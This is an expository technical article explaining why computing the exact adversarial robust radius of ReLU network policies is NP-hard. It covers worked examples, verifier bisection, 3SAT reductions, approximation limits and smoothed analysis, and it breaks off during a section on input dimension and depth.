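# Why the exact robust radius of a large deep network is so costly to compute

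## What the robust radius is and what finding it requires

The robust radius of a neural-network policy at a given observation is the size of the smallest change to that observation that makes the policy choose a different action. A policy is a function that maps what an agent observes, such as a camera frame or a row of sensor readings, to an action. The concept comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that a trained network gets wrong even though they differ from ordinary inputs by an amount too small for a person to notice. Policies trained by reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward by trial and error, have the same weakness. This weakness matters even without an attacker, because a noisy sensor also changes observations.

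The robust radius measures how large a disturbance to an observation must be to change what the agent does. If a policy has radius 0.05 at some observation, no disturbance smaller than 0.05, malicious or accidental, changes the agent's action there, but some disturbance of about that size does. The radius is easy to compute for simple functions, but nobody knows an efficient way to compute it exactly for ordinary deep networks, and complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that none exists.

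### Scores, norms and the definition

A network policy with a finite list of actions computes a score g_a(s) for each action a from the observation s, and the agent takes the action with the highest score, so π(s) = argmax_a g_a(s). An image classifier that scores ten digits and outputs the top one is the same kind of function, with labels in place of actions. Results about classifiers therefore also apply to these policies, and much of the evidence on exact radii comes from networks that classify handwritten digits.

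A norm measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. The two can give very different numbers for the same change, so a radius is meaningful only if its norm is specified. For example, if every pixel of a 28 by 28 greyscale image (784 coordinates) is brightened by 0.01, the change has an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 and an ℓ2 size of 0.01 × √784 = 0.28.

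Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, define the robust radius of a policy π at s as

R(π, s) = inf { ‖s′ − s‖∞ : s′ ∈ S, π(s′) ≠ π(s) },

where S is the set of possible observations. In words: collect every observation at which the policy does something else, and take the distance to the nearest. The formula has an infimum (a greatest lower bound) instead of a minimum because a nearest one may not exist. On the boundary between two actions the scores tie, and if the tie goes to the original action, the decision only changes just beyond the boundary. For the ℓ2 radius, put the ℓ2 norm in the same formula.

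Nie and colleagues want to train a policy whose radius is at least a chosen ε at every state. They say that finding the radius accurately takes too much computation for typical network policies, so they build a network with bounded sensitivity instead.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a robustness guarantee shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. For example, a policy may have a large radius at an input where it steers into a wall.

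### What the scores reveal about the radius

Running the network once gives the margin, which is the highest score minus the second-highest. But the margin alone puts no bound on the robust radius, because multiplying every score by 100 makes the margin 100 times larger without changing any decision or radius.

To get a lower bound on the radius from the margin, we need to know how fast the scores can change as the observation changes. The Lipschitz constant L of the score function g measures this. It is the smallest number for which ‖g(s) − g(s′)‖ ≤ L‖s − s′‖ holds for every pair of observations. In the ℓ∞ norm, if the observation moves by r, each score moves by at most Lr, so the gap between the top score and any rival shrinks by at most 2Lr. The action cannot change as long as 2Lr is less than the margin, so R(π, s) ≥ margin/(2L). In the ℓ2 norm, the factor 2 becomes √2, by a general formula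 from Brau and colleagues. They also point out that every feed-forward network built from standard layers (attention layers aside) has a finite Lipschitz constant, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown. Since L describes the worst pair of observations anywhere, the bound can fall far short of the true radius at an observation where the scores change slowly.

For a linear policy no such slack is necessary. Let each score be w_a·s + b_a, a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, and let S be the whole space. If a is the chosen action, the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest observation at which a rival b draws level is

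(g_a(s) − g_b(s)) / ‖w_a − w_b‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the coefficients. (A change of r in every coordinate, each in the worse direction, lowers the score gap by r times that sum.) The smallest of these distances over all rivals is the exact radius. With ten actions that takes nine divisions.

### A network with two ReLUs

The most common deep networks are piecewise linear. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, then applies an activation function. This is usually the ReLU, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern at a given network input is the list of which ReLUs are on and which are off.

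When the activation pattern is fixed, each ReLU is either the identity or zero, so the whole network is an affine function (weighted sums plus constants). A piece of input space on which this happens is called a linear region, but Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of the term in common use. The simplest one, which suits verification, defines a linear region as the set of all inputs that share one activation pattern. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that such a region is always convex. Two neighbouring regions may have the same affine function, which is one reason the other definitions give different counts.

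A policy small enough to solve by hand shows what exactness involves. It has two input coordinates, two actions A and B, and the scores

f_A(x) = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), f_B(x) = 0.

Ties go to A. At the observation s = (0, 0), the scores of A and B are 1 and 0, so the policy chooses A with margin 1. We want to find how far the observation must move, in the ℓ∞ norm, before B wins. The inputs of the two ReLUs are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The ReLUs have four on-off patterns, and f_A is affine on each.

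| Pattern | Where it holds | f_A there | A nearest point with f_A = 0 | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both off | x₁ ≤ −\|x₂\| | 1 | none | – |
| z₁ on, z₂ off | x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | (½, ½) | ½ |
| z₁ off, z₂ on | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ > x₂ | 1 − x₁ + x₂ | (½, −½) | ½ |
| both on | x₁ > \|x₂\| | 1 − 2x₁ | (½, 0) | ½ |

With both ReLUs off, A always wins. With only z₁ on, B wins once x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, and a change of ℓ∞ size r raises that sum to at most 2r, so r must reach ½. The case with only z₂ on is its mirror image. With both on, the x₂ terms cancel and B wins once x₁ exceeds ½. Each distance agrees with the formula for linear policies, but unlike a linear policy, each piece also requires checking that the point found lies in the region where the affine function is valid. All the points do, so the exact robust radius at s is ½.

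Bounding each ReLU separately avoids the case analysis. If the observation moves by at most r, then z₁ and z₂ each lie between −2r and 2r, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2r. Subtracting the largest possible value of both gives f_A ≥ 1 − 4r, which is positive as long as r is below ¼. This proves that no change smaller than ¼ alters the decision, but the exact robust radius is ½, twice as large.

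The loss has a definite cause. ReLU(z₁) reaches 2r only at the corner (r, r) of the square of allowed observations, and ReLU(z₂) reaches 2r only at the corner (r, −r). No observation sits at both corners. The true minimum of f_A over the square is 1 − 2r, but to see that one has to keep track of the fact that both ReLUs read the same x₁ and x₂, and the separate ranges discard it. (The Lipschitz bound also gives ¼ here, for a different reason. L is 2 and the margin 1, and the formula margin/(2L) allows for a rise in B's score, which in this policy is constant.)

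### Exact value, attack and certificate

The number ¼ is a certificate, meaning a proven lower bound on the robust radius. A certificate may be far below the true value. Zero, for example, is a valid but worthless certificate for every policy. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, therefore want a bound that is above zero, reasonably close to the exact radius, and obtainable in reasonable time.

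Attacks give upper bounds on the radius. An attack is a search, usually one that follows the gradient of the scores, for a nearby observation with a different decision. If it finds one at distance 0.6, the radius is at most 0.6. If it finds nothing, we learn little, because a better search might have succeeded. A certificate gives a lower bound, so a certificate and an attack together give a range for the exact radius, and they determine it only when the two bounds are equal.

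In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how close an attack comes to the true minimum distance on a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They took ten images and, for each of the nine wrong digits, looked for the smallest ℓ∞ change that would make the network output that digit. They first ran a strong gradient attack, then used an exact solver called Reluplex to search for the true minimum to within 0.001. The solver finished 38 of the 90 searches. On those, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the proven minimum averaged 0.038, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

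The attack does well on average, but in some cases the nearest changed image was 30 or 40 percent closer than the one it found, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. The 38 searches the solver finished are also unlikely to be a fair sample. The attack's average distance over all 90 searches was 0.063, which suggests that the unfinished searches were those with larger distances, where the solver has more space to rule out.

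### From yes-or-no answers to a radius

Most verifiers, including Reluplex, take a network, an observation and a radius ε, and check whether changing the observation by at most ε can alter the decision. They do not output a radius. Verification is exact, or complete, if the program always reaches the right answer given enough time. An incomplete verifier may also return "unknown".

With a complete verifier, bisection can find the radius to any tolerance. It works because the verifier's answers are monotone, meaning that if no change of size 0.3 or less alters the decision, no change of size 0.2 or less does either. Bisection keeps an interval that contains the radius and calls the verifier at the midpoint. If no change up to that size alters the decision, the midpoint becomes the new lower end of the interval. Otherwise it becomes the new upper end. Each call halves the interval, so ten calls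 shrink an interval of length 1 to 1/1024, just under 0.001. In general, the number of calls is log₂(starting length / tolerance), rounded up.

For the two-ReLU policy, one might start with the certificate ¼ and an attack that found (0.6, 0.1), which give the interval [0.25, 0.6]. Queries show that 0.425 is safe, 0.5125 is not, and 0.46875 is safe, which leaves [0.46875, 0.5125] around the true value of ½. Narrowing the interval to a width of 0.001 would take nine calls instead of ten, so good starting bounds reduce the number of calls only slightly.

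*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly sharper version. When the verifier finds an observation with a changed decision, the search lowers its upper end to that observation's distance, which may be well below the midpoint. The procedure was applied to 1,000 images of handwritten digits with a tolerance of 0.001, and it determined the radius for 160 of them within the time limit. Reusing what the solver had learned from queries at larger radii raised that to 185, which left 815 unresolved.

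Ten calls to the verifier are few, so the difficulty must lie in how long each call takes, and that time varies. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, note that running time tends to become prohibitive near the decision boundary. Bisection converges on that boundary, so the early queries, at radii that are plainly safe or unsafe, may be quick, but the last few, which supply the final decimals, fall where the verifier is slowest.

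With an incomplete verifier, the same loop runs faster but converges to a different radius. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) calls the result of bisection with a complete verifier the "exact robustness radius" and the result with an incomplete one "approximate". The approximate value is a certificate, the largest radius the verifier can prove, and further bisection does not close the gap between it and the true radius. On the two-ReLU policy, for example, the loop with the separate-ranges argument as its verifier converges to ¼, to any desired precision.

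### Why checking every pattern fails

The method used in the hand calculation works for any ReLU network: solve the easy affine problem on each activation pattern and keep the smallest distance. Two ReLUs required four cases, and N ReLUs can require up to 2^N. For a very small network with N = 100, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ patterns, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about forty trillion years.

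Many of those patterns may be empty, meaning that no input produces them. If one ReLU takes x₁ as its input and another takes x₁ − 1, the second cannot be on while the first is off. Hanin and Rolnick give the number of nonempty patterns, or regions, for one hidden layer of m ReLUs in general position (as with randomly chosen weights) on n input coordinates. It is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(m, i) for i from 0 to n. With 100 ReLUs and two input coordinates, that makes 5,051 regions, which a laptop can enumerate. But when there are at least as many input coordinates as ReLUs, the sum is the full 2^m, so a layer of 100 such ReLUs on a 784-pixel image has 2^100 regions.

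Not every pattern matters for a given query. Weng and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound on each ReLU's input over all changes of size at most ε. A ReLU stays on if both bounds are positive and off if both are negative. Only ReLUs whose range straddles zero are undecided, and k undecided ReLUs leave at most 2^k patterns to consider. k may be small when ε is small, but it tends to grow with ε, so the bounds tend to rule out fewer patterns when the radius to be established is large.

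Sometimes a single region is enough to find the exact radius. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proves that if the decision boundary computed inside the region of s is closer to s than the region's edge, the distance to that boundary is the exact radius. In the two-ReLU policy, this happens at (0.4, 0), where both ReLUs are on. The region's edge is 0.2 away and the boundary line x₁ = ½ is 0.1 away, so the radius is 0.1 and the other three patterns are irrelevant. When the edge is closer, the method gives only the distance to the edge, as a certified lower bound on the radius. At (0, 0), z₁ and z₂ are both zero, so the point is on the edge and the bound is trivially zero. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) also attributes the difficulty of ReLU networks to the number of relevant regions and the way the pieces of the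 decision boundary fit together across them, since each piece is easy to handle alone.

None of this rules out a cleverer algorithm that never lists patterns. The argument against one comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how the time to solve them grows with the size of the input. P contains the yes-or-no problems that can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. NP contains those for which a "yes" can be checked in polynomial time, given the right hint. The question "Does some observation within ε of s change the action?" is in NP. The hint is the observation itself, which can be checked by measuring its distance from s and running the network once. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, points out that an "unsafe" answer needs only one witness, whereas a "safe" answer is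 a claim about every input in the set.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. NP includes many scheduling, routing and logic problems for which people have sought such an algorithm for decades without success, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard; the proof encodes a logic formula as a network. Computing the exact radius is at least as hard, because anyone who could do it quickly could also verify the network quickly by comparing the radius with ε. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so there may still be many networks and observations, including (0.4, 0), for which the exact radius can be found quickly.

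## A logic formula written as a network: the proof that the exact radius is hard to compute

The proof starts from a problem in logic, 3SAT. A 3SAT formula has n variables X₁, …, Xₙ, each of which can be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation (X₂ or ¬X₂), and a clause is three literals joined by "or". The formula joins m clauses by "and", so an assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies the formula if every clause has at least one true literal. Take

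(X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ X₃).

Every assignment with X₃ true satisfies the formula. If X₁ and X₂ are true and X₃ is false, the second clause has no true literal, so the assignment fails.

The 3SAT problem is to decide whether a given formula has any satisfying assignment. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, and every known algorithm takes exponential time on some formulas. 3SAT is in NP because a proposed assignment can be checked quickly. It is also NP-hard, and problems with both properties are called NP-complete.

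A reduction from 3SAT is enough to show that exact verification is also NP-hard. The reduction is a fast procedure that turns any 3SAT formula into a network, an observation and a radius, such that some change to the observation within the radius alters the network's decision exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Anyone with a fast exact verifier could then solve 3SAT fast.

### The first proof and its repair

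Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the paper that introduced the solver of that name, gave such a reduction in an appendix. Their question was slightly more general than robustness: given linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, does any input meet both? They wrote true as 1 and false as 0, and computed each clause from its three literal values q₁, q₂, q₃ as

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

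Each clause's value is 1 if at least one of its three literals is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the clause values, and the output constraint requires the total to be m.

The recipe works as long as every input is exactly 0 or 1, but a network accepts any real number. When every input is ½, every literal is also ½, so the three values in each clause add up to 1.5 and every clause comes out as 1, even if the formula is unsatisfiable. To prevent this, Katz and colleagues added a check on each input x. It computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 pass.

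Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that this claim is false. For any x between ε and 1 − ε the guard outputs 0, which is an allowed value, so every input from 0 to 1 passes. The all-½ point passes too, so every formula would count as satisfiable under this construction. Sälzer and Lange replaced the guard with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ and required it to be zero. This expression equals |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues fixed the error differently in an extended version of their paper.

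The proof of the other half of NP-completeness, that the problem is in NP, also had a gap. The natural hint for a "yes" answer is the input itself, but a hint must be short, and a real number can have any number of digits. Katz and colleagues gave no bound on the input's length, and according to Sälzer and Lange, neither did the extended version. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation pattern as the hint, which takes one bit per ReLU. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is affine, and the question becomes a linear program (a system of linear inequalities), which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

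*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), the expanded journal version, derives the missing bound from this argument. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length, so whenever a suitable input exists, a short one exists too. The pattern argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed k while the rest of the network grows, there are at most 2^k patterns to try, and verification takes polynomial time.

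None of this changed the theorem, which Sälzer and Lange never doubted and which has other proofs. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) give their own proof that finding the worst-case change to a ReLU network's input is NP-hard. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) study the exact question that defines the radius, namely whether a ReLU classifier gives a different label to any input within ε of a given input. They prove this question NP-complete for the ℓ∞ norm and extend the result to other ℓp norms. They assume that all inputs have a fixed number of bits, as image files do, which ensures that the hint is always short.

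### A network that counts satisfied clauses

Soltanalian's technical report of July 2026 contains a version of the reduction that is easy to check by hand and needs no separate guard. The network has one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable. The literal Xᵢ has the value xᵢ, and ¬Xᵢ has the value 1 − xᵢ. For a clause with literal values ℓ₁, ℓ₂, ℓ₃ and mean L = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃)/3, the network has four ReLUs, all in a single hidden layer:

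- three literal units ReLU(ℓⱼ − ½), each with output weight 2/3;
- one overflow unit ReLU(L − 1/3), with output weight −1.

The output g(x) is the weighted sum over all clauses. When every input is 0 or 1, a true literal adds ½ × 2/3 = 1/3 and a false one adds 0. A clause with two or three true literals would add too much, so the overflow unit subtracts the excess.

| True literals in the clause | Literal units add | Overflow unit subtracts | Clause contributes |
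|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

So if an assignment leaves u clauses false, g equals (m − u)/3 at the corresponding corner of the box [0,1]ⁿ. Let u* be the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. Soltanalian's theorem states that the maximum over the whole box, fractional inputs included, is

max g = (m − u*)/3.

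For fractional inputs, let δ be the distance from a literal's value ℓ to the nearer of 0 and 1. A literal unit, with its weight, contributes exactly (ℓ − δ)/3. If ℓ is at most ½, then δ = ℓ and both expressions are zero. If ℓ is larger, then δ = 1 − ℓ and both equal (1 − 2δ)/3. Let D be the sum of the three distances in a clause. Adding up the four units, the clause contributes

L − D/3 − ReLU(L − 1/3) = min(L, 1/3) − D/3.

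The term D/3 penalizes every input that is neither 0 nor 1. Rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 (with ½ going to 1) never lowers any clause's contribution. If a clause is true after rounding, it contributes 1/3, and by the formula it could not have contributed more before. If it is false after rounding, all three literal values were at most ½ before, so each equalled its own distance and L was D/3. The clause then contributed min(D/3, 1/3) − D/3, which is never positive, and after rounding it contributes 0. Some corner of the box therefore always attains the maximum.

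At the all-½ point that defeated the first construction, every clause now contributes 1/3 − ½ = −1/6.

Soltanalian also checked the theorem numerically. For 18 random formulas, with networks of 72 to 188 ReLUs, an exact optimizer found the maximum of g and a full search over assignments found u*. The two sides agreed up to rounding error.

The hardness result does not depend on this particular choice of units. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, builds a different network, with two hidden layers. At each corner it outputs the number of satisfied clauses, and at any other point it outputs no more than at the corner to which the point rounds. Soltanalian mentions a simpler construction from graph theory, in which every node i of a graph has an input xᵢ and every edge between nodes i and j has two ReLUs that compute |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The largest value that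 the sum over all edges reaches in the box is the largest number of edges that can run between the two groups when the nodes are split into two, and finding that number is also NP-hard.

### From the formula to a radius

Soltanalian's theorem is about the maximum of g on a box. A short derivation turns it into a statement about the robust radius. The box [0,1]ⁿ is the set of all points within ℓ∞ distance ½ of its centre c = (½, …, ½). Take a policy with two actions and the scores

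f_A(x) = (m − ½)/3, f_B(x) = g(x).

At the centre, g is −m/6 and f_A is positive, so the policy chooses A. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every assignment leaves at least one clause false, so g is at most (m − 1)/3 anywhere in the box, which is below f_A. No change of size ½ or less then alters the action, so the radius is at least ½. If the formula is satisfiable, g reaches m/3 at some corner, which is above f_A. Because g is continuous, the policy also chooses B slightly inside that corner, so the radius is below ½.

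So the radius at c is below ½ exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Writing down the network takes time proportional to the length of the formula, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the exact radius would solve 3SAT in polynomial time, which would mean that P equals NP.

For satisfiable formulas, the clause formula also gives the exact radius. Within distance r ≤ ½ of the centre, every δ is at least ½ − r, so a clause contributes at most 1/3 − (½ − r) = r − 1/6. Every clause reaches this bound on the straight line from c to a satisfying corner. B therefore first exceeds A when m(r − 1/6) passes (m − ½)/3, so the exact radius is ½ − 1/(6m).

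Three variables allow eight different clauses that use each variable once, with or without a negation. The formula with all eight is unsatisfiable, because each assignment makes exactly one of them false. Its network has 32 ReLUs and a maximum of 7/3, and f_A is 2.5, so the radius is at least ½. If a copy of another clause replaces one of the eight, the formula becomes satisfiable, the maximum rises to 8/3, and the radius falls to ½ − 1/48, about 0.479. Trying all eight corners is enough to tell these two cases apart, but a formula with 100 variables has 2^100 corners, far too many to try.

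### Why "robust" is harder to check than "not robust"

A single observation at which B wins proves that the radius of a clause network is below ½. No single observation can prove that the radius is at least ½, because that is true only if all 2ⁿ assignments fail. Many unsatisfiable formulas have a short proof that every assignment fails, for example when a few clauses contradict each other, but nobody knows a kind of proof that stays short for all of them.

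The class coNP contains the questions whose "no" answers are quick to check given the right hint. Marro and Lombardi show that "Is this classifier robust within ε at this input?" is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest questions in the class. If every "yes" answer to it also had a short, quickly checked proof, NP and coNP would be the same class, but most complexity theorists believe they are different.

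A user of an exact solver therefore has more reason to trust the answer "not robust" than the answer "robust". When a solver reports "not robust", it can also output the changed observation, which the user can check. To report "robust", it has to work through a set of cases, possibly a very large one, and a bug anywhere in that work can make the answer wrong. Katz and colleagues listed several improvements they still had to make, including proofs that an outside program could check.

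Marro and Lombardi study the corresponding training problem of deciding whether some setting of a ReLU network's weights makes it robust at a single given input. This question has the form "there are weights such that for all changes to the input…", and they show that it is complete for a higher complexity class called Σ₂ᵖ. Researchers conjecture that such problems would stay hard even for a computer that could answer every NP question instantly.

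### Approximate answers

A certificate that is always at least 90 percent of the exact radius may be enough for most engineering purposes, and the derivation above does not rule one out. With 1,000 clauses, the radius is about 0.4998 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 0.5 if it is not, so a method with even a one percent error cannot distinguish the two cases.

Weng and colleagues prove a much stronger result, but for a different norm, ℓ1, which measures the size of a change by adding up the absolute changes in all coordinates. They show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound on the ℓ1 radius within a factor (1 − o(1)) ln n of the true value, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) is a term that goes to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2. The theorem describes growth with n, so it does not determine the factor achievable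 for any particular network.

Their proof uses the set cover problem instead of 3SAT: given a collection of d sets, find the fewest that together contain all n elements. Earlier work had shown that approximating this number within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n is NP-hard. The network has one input per set, and the observation is the all-zero point. Each input passes through a pair of ReLUs whose combined output is negative below 1/d, zero in the middle, and positive only above 1 − 1/d. For each element, the network takes the maximum of these combined outputs over the sets that contain it, and the network's output is the minimum over all elements. The output therefore turns positive only if every element belongs to some set whose input is above 1 − 1/d. Raising an input only partway doesn't help, and raising it past that threshold adds at least 1 − 1/d to the ℓ1 distance. The ℓ1 radius of this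 network is therefore (1 − 1/d) times the size of the smallest cover, so a good approximation of the radius would also give a good approximation of that size.

(In the proof n counts the elements. The network also needs ReLUs for the sets and for the maxima, so in terms of all neurons the factor may be a smaller multiple of the logarithm. It still grows without limit.)

Weng and colleagues also prove a stronger version under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3SAT has no algorithm faster than exponential in the worst case. Under that hypothesis, there is a fixed c between 0 and 1 such that no algorithm with running time 2^(o(n^c)) can guarantee the factor.

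The proof does not carry over directly to the ℓ∞ norm. It relies on every chosen set adding to the ℓ1 distance, while in ℓ∞ raising all the inputs by the same amount is no larger a change than raising one. The clause network still gives a weaker result for ℓ∞. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false, even with a promise that the formula is one or the other. With f_A set to 19m/60, the same calculation as before gives a radius of 29/60, about 0.483, if the formula is satisfiable. Otherwise g never exceeds 18m/60 in the box, and the radius is at least ½. An efficient method whose ℓ∞ certificate was always at least 97 percent of the true radius would distinguish the two kinds of formula, so none exists unless P = NP. This argument does not rule out an efficient method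 with a guarantee of 90 percent.

All these results concern guarantees, so a fast method may still come close to the true radius on most networks without a guarantee for the rest. Weng and colleagues present their theorem as motivation for such fast bounds.

### Random weights

The clause network uses the simple weights 1, ½, 1/3 and 2/3, but the hardness does not depend on these particular values. Sälzer and Lange prove that verification stays NP-hard when all weights and biases come from a set of just three numbers, which are zero, any one positive rational and any one negative rational. These networks are still highly regular, so the proof only partly answers whether the hardness would persist in a network with less regular weights.

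Soltanalian's main theorem addresses the suspicion using smoothed analysis. An adversary picks the worst network it can, random noise shifts every weight and bias, and the running time is averaged over the noise. Spielman and Teng introduced this method to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programs is fast in practice, although some artificial inputs make it exponentially slow. A little noise in those inputs removes the slowdown. If noise had the same effect on the hard networks, exact verification could be fast on average.

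Under a standard assumption, exact verification remains hard when a small amount of random noise is added to the network. Soltanalian adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every coefficient of a network whose coefficients lie between −1 and 1, then rounds the results to finite precision. Soltanalian proves that no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every such network, unless NP ⊆ BPP. BPP is the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error, and it is generally believed not to contain NP.

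The proof uses Håstad's formulas again because noise could change the answer for an ordinary formula. An unsatisfiable ordinary formula may fail by only one clause, so the gap in g between "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" can be 1/3 however large the network is, while the combined effect of noise in all the weights grows with m. For Håstad's formulas, the gap grows with m too. The maximum of g is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0.3m if it is not, so a threshold of 19m/60 leaves a margin of at least m/60, about 0.017m, on both sides. Soltanalian bounds the change in g by a weighted sum of the changes in all coefficients, and at noise 2⁻¹¹ this bound averages about 0.009m. The sum concentrates around its average as m grows, and the probability that noise flips the answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04 percent because m is at least 64. A fast verifier for noisy networks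 would therefore solve the original problem almost every time.

Simulations of networks built from copies of a three-variable block illustrate the two kinds of scaling. With one block, the proof's bound protected the answer in half of the trials up to a noise level of about 0.0011. With 128 blocks, that level was still about 0.0011 when every block contained a failing clause, but it fell to 0.0000085 when only one block did.

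The noise in the theorem is small, and Soltanalian did not try to find the largest level at which the result holds. In a separate simulation, at noise 0.042, the correct answer survived in about 70 percent of single blocks and in 99 percent of 128-block networks. At 0.063, the rate no longer came close to 100 percent in larger networks. The theorem does not establish whether verification becomes easy on average at such levels. An adversary still chooses the network before noise is added, so the result does not cover networks with purely random weights.

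The formula for max g takes a few lines to check, but the smoothed theorem has a longer proof with more places for an error. It comes from a single-author technical report by Soltanalian, who acknowledges using language models substantially to explore the proof, audit it and draft the text. Wurm describes the result two months later and raises no objection, but that doesn't show that Wurm checked the proof.

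### Networks that nobody trained

These proofs build every network from a formula, a set system or a graph instead of training it on data, and no theorem here shows that trained networks resemble the constructed ones. Marro and Lombardi say that they chose their networks without considering how likely such networks are to occur in practice, and that proofs about average cases remain very difficult except in special settings. Soltanalian writes that the smoothed theorem does not predict how long a verifier will take on networks trained on a particular kind of data.

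Sälzer and Lange argue that real networks easily meet the conditions for hardness, since one hidden layer and three different weights suffice. They are right about the conditions, but this shows only that some networks with realistic architectures are hard, and most could still be easy. 3SAT, the standard example of this difference, is NP-complete, yet solvers handle many large formulas from industry. Katz and colleagues cite that experience as a reason to expect reasonable performance on networks too.

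Marro and Lombardi computed exact distances to the decision boundary for small trained classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They then ran seven standard attacks on the same inputs and kept the smallest distance found for each input. On average, these distances were between 2 and 5 percent too large, so for these networks the attacks gave a close estimate without an exact solver. But the estimate is only an upper bound, so it can't guarantee that any particular input is safe from smaller changes. The comparison also required networks small enough for exact computation.

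The theorems establish that no polynomial-time method can be exact on all ReLU networks, unless P = NP. A method that is fast on trained networks must use a property that the clause networks lack. Soltanalian names several candidates that the results leave open, including a fixed number of input dimensions, a limited number of unstable neurons (ReLUs that can be on or off within the set being checked), special architectures, and margins that training produces. The clause network lacks the first two. It has as many input dimensions as the formula has variables, and when each clause uses three different variables, all 4m of its ReLUs are unstable on the box.

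## How input dimension, width, depth and nonlinearity raise the cost

The clause network has one input for every variable in its formula, so hard formulas produce policies that observe very many numbers. Many real policies observe only a few. For example, a policy in a standard reinforcement learning exercise balances a pole on a moving cart using four readings: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turning. The NP-hardness proof does not show whether the exact radius of a policy with so few inputs is easy to compute.

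In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) study how the cost grows with the number of inputs d and the number of layers ℓ. A zonotope is the shape formed by adding line segments, and some questions about networks with one hidden layer are equivalent to questions about zonotopes. Here ℓ includes the output layer, so a network has ℓ − 1 hidden layers, and n is the largest number of ReLUs in any of them.

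### One linear program per region

Each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches on or off where its weighted sum is zero, which is a hyperplane in the d-dimensional input space (a line when d = 2, a plane when d = 3). The layer's n hyperplanes cut the space into at most about n^d cells, and no first-layer ReLU switches inside a cell. The inputs of the second-layer ReLUs are therefore affine functions of the observation within each cell, so these ReLUs also switch on hyperplanes and cut the cell into at most about n^d pieces. Every hidden layer multiplies the count by at most this factor, so the network has O(n^((ℓ−1)d)) regions.

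The enumeration algorithm of Froese and colleagues follows the same steps. It keeps a list of regions, each with its inequalities and its affine function. For each new layer, it cuts every region along the new hyperplanes and uses a linear program to discard the pieces that are empty or flat. To verify a property, it solves one linear program per region for each output constraint. The same list gives the exact ℓ∞ radius without bisection. For each region and each rival action, a linear program finds the smallest r such that some point in the region, within r of the observation, makes the rival's output equal to the chosen action's. The radius is the smallest r over all regions and rivals, excluding ties that never turn into a different decision.

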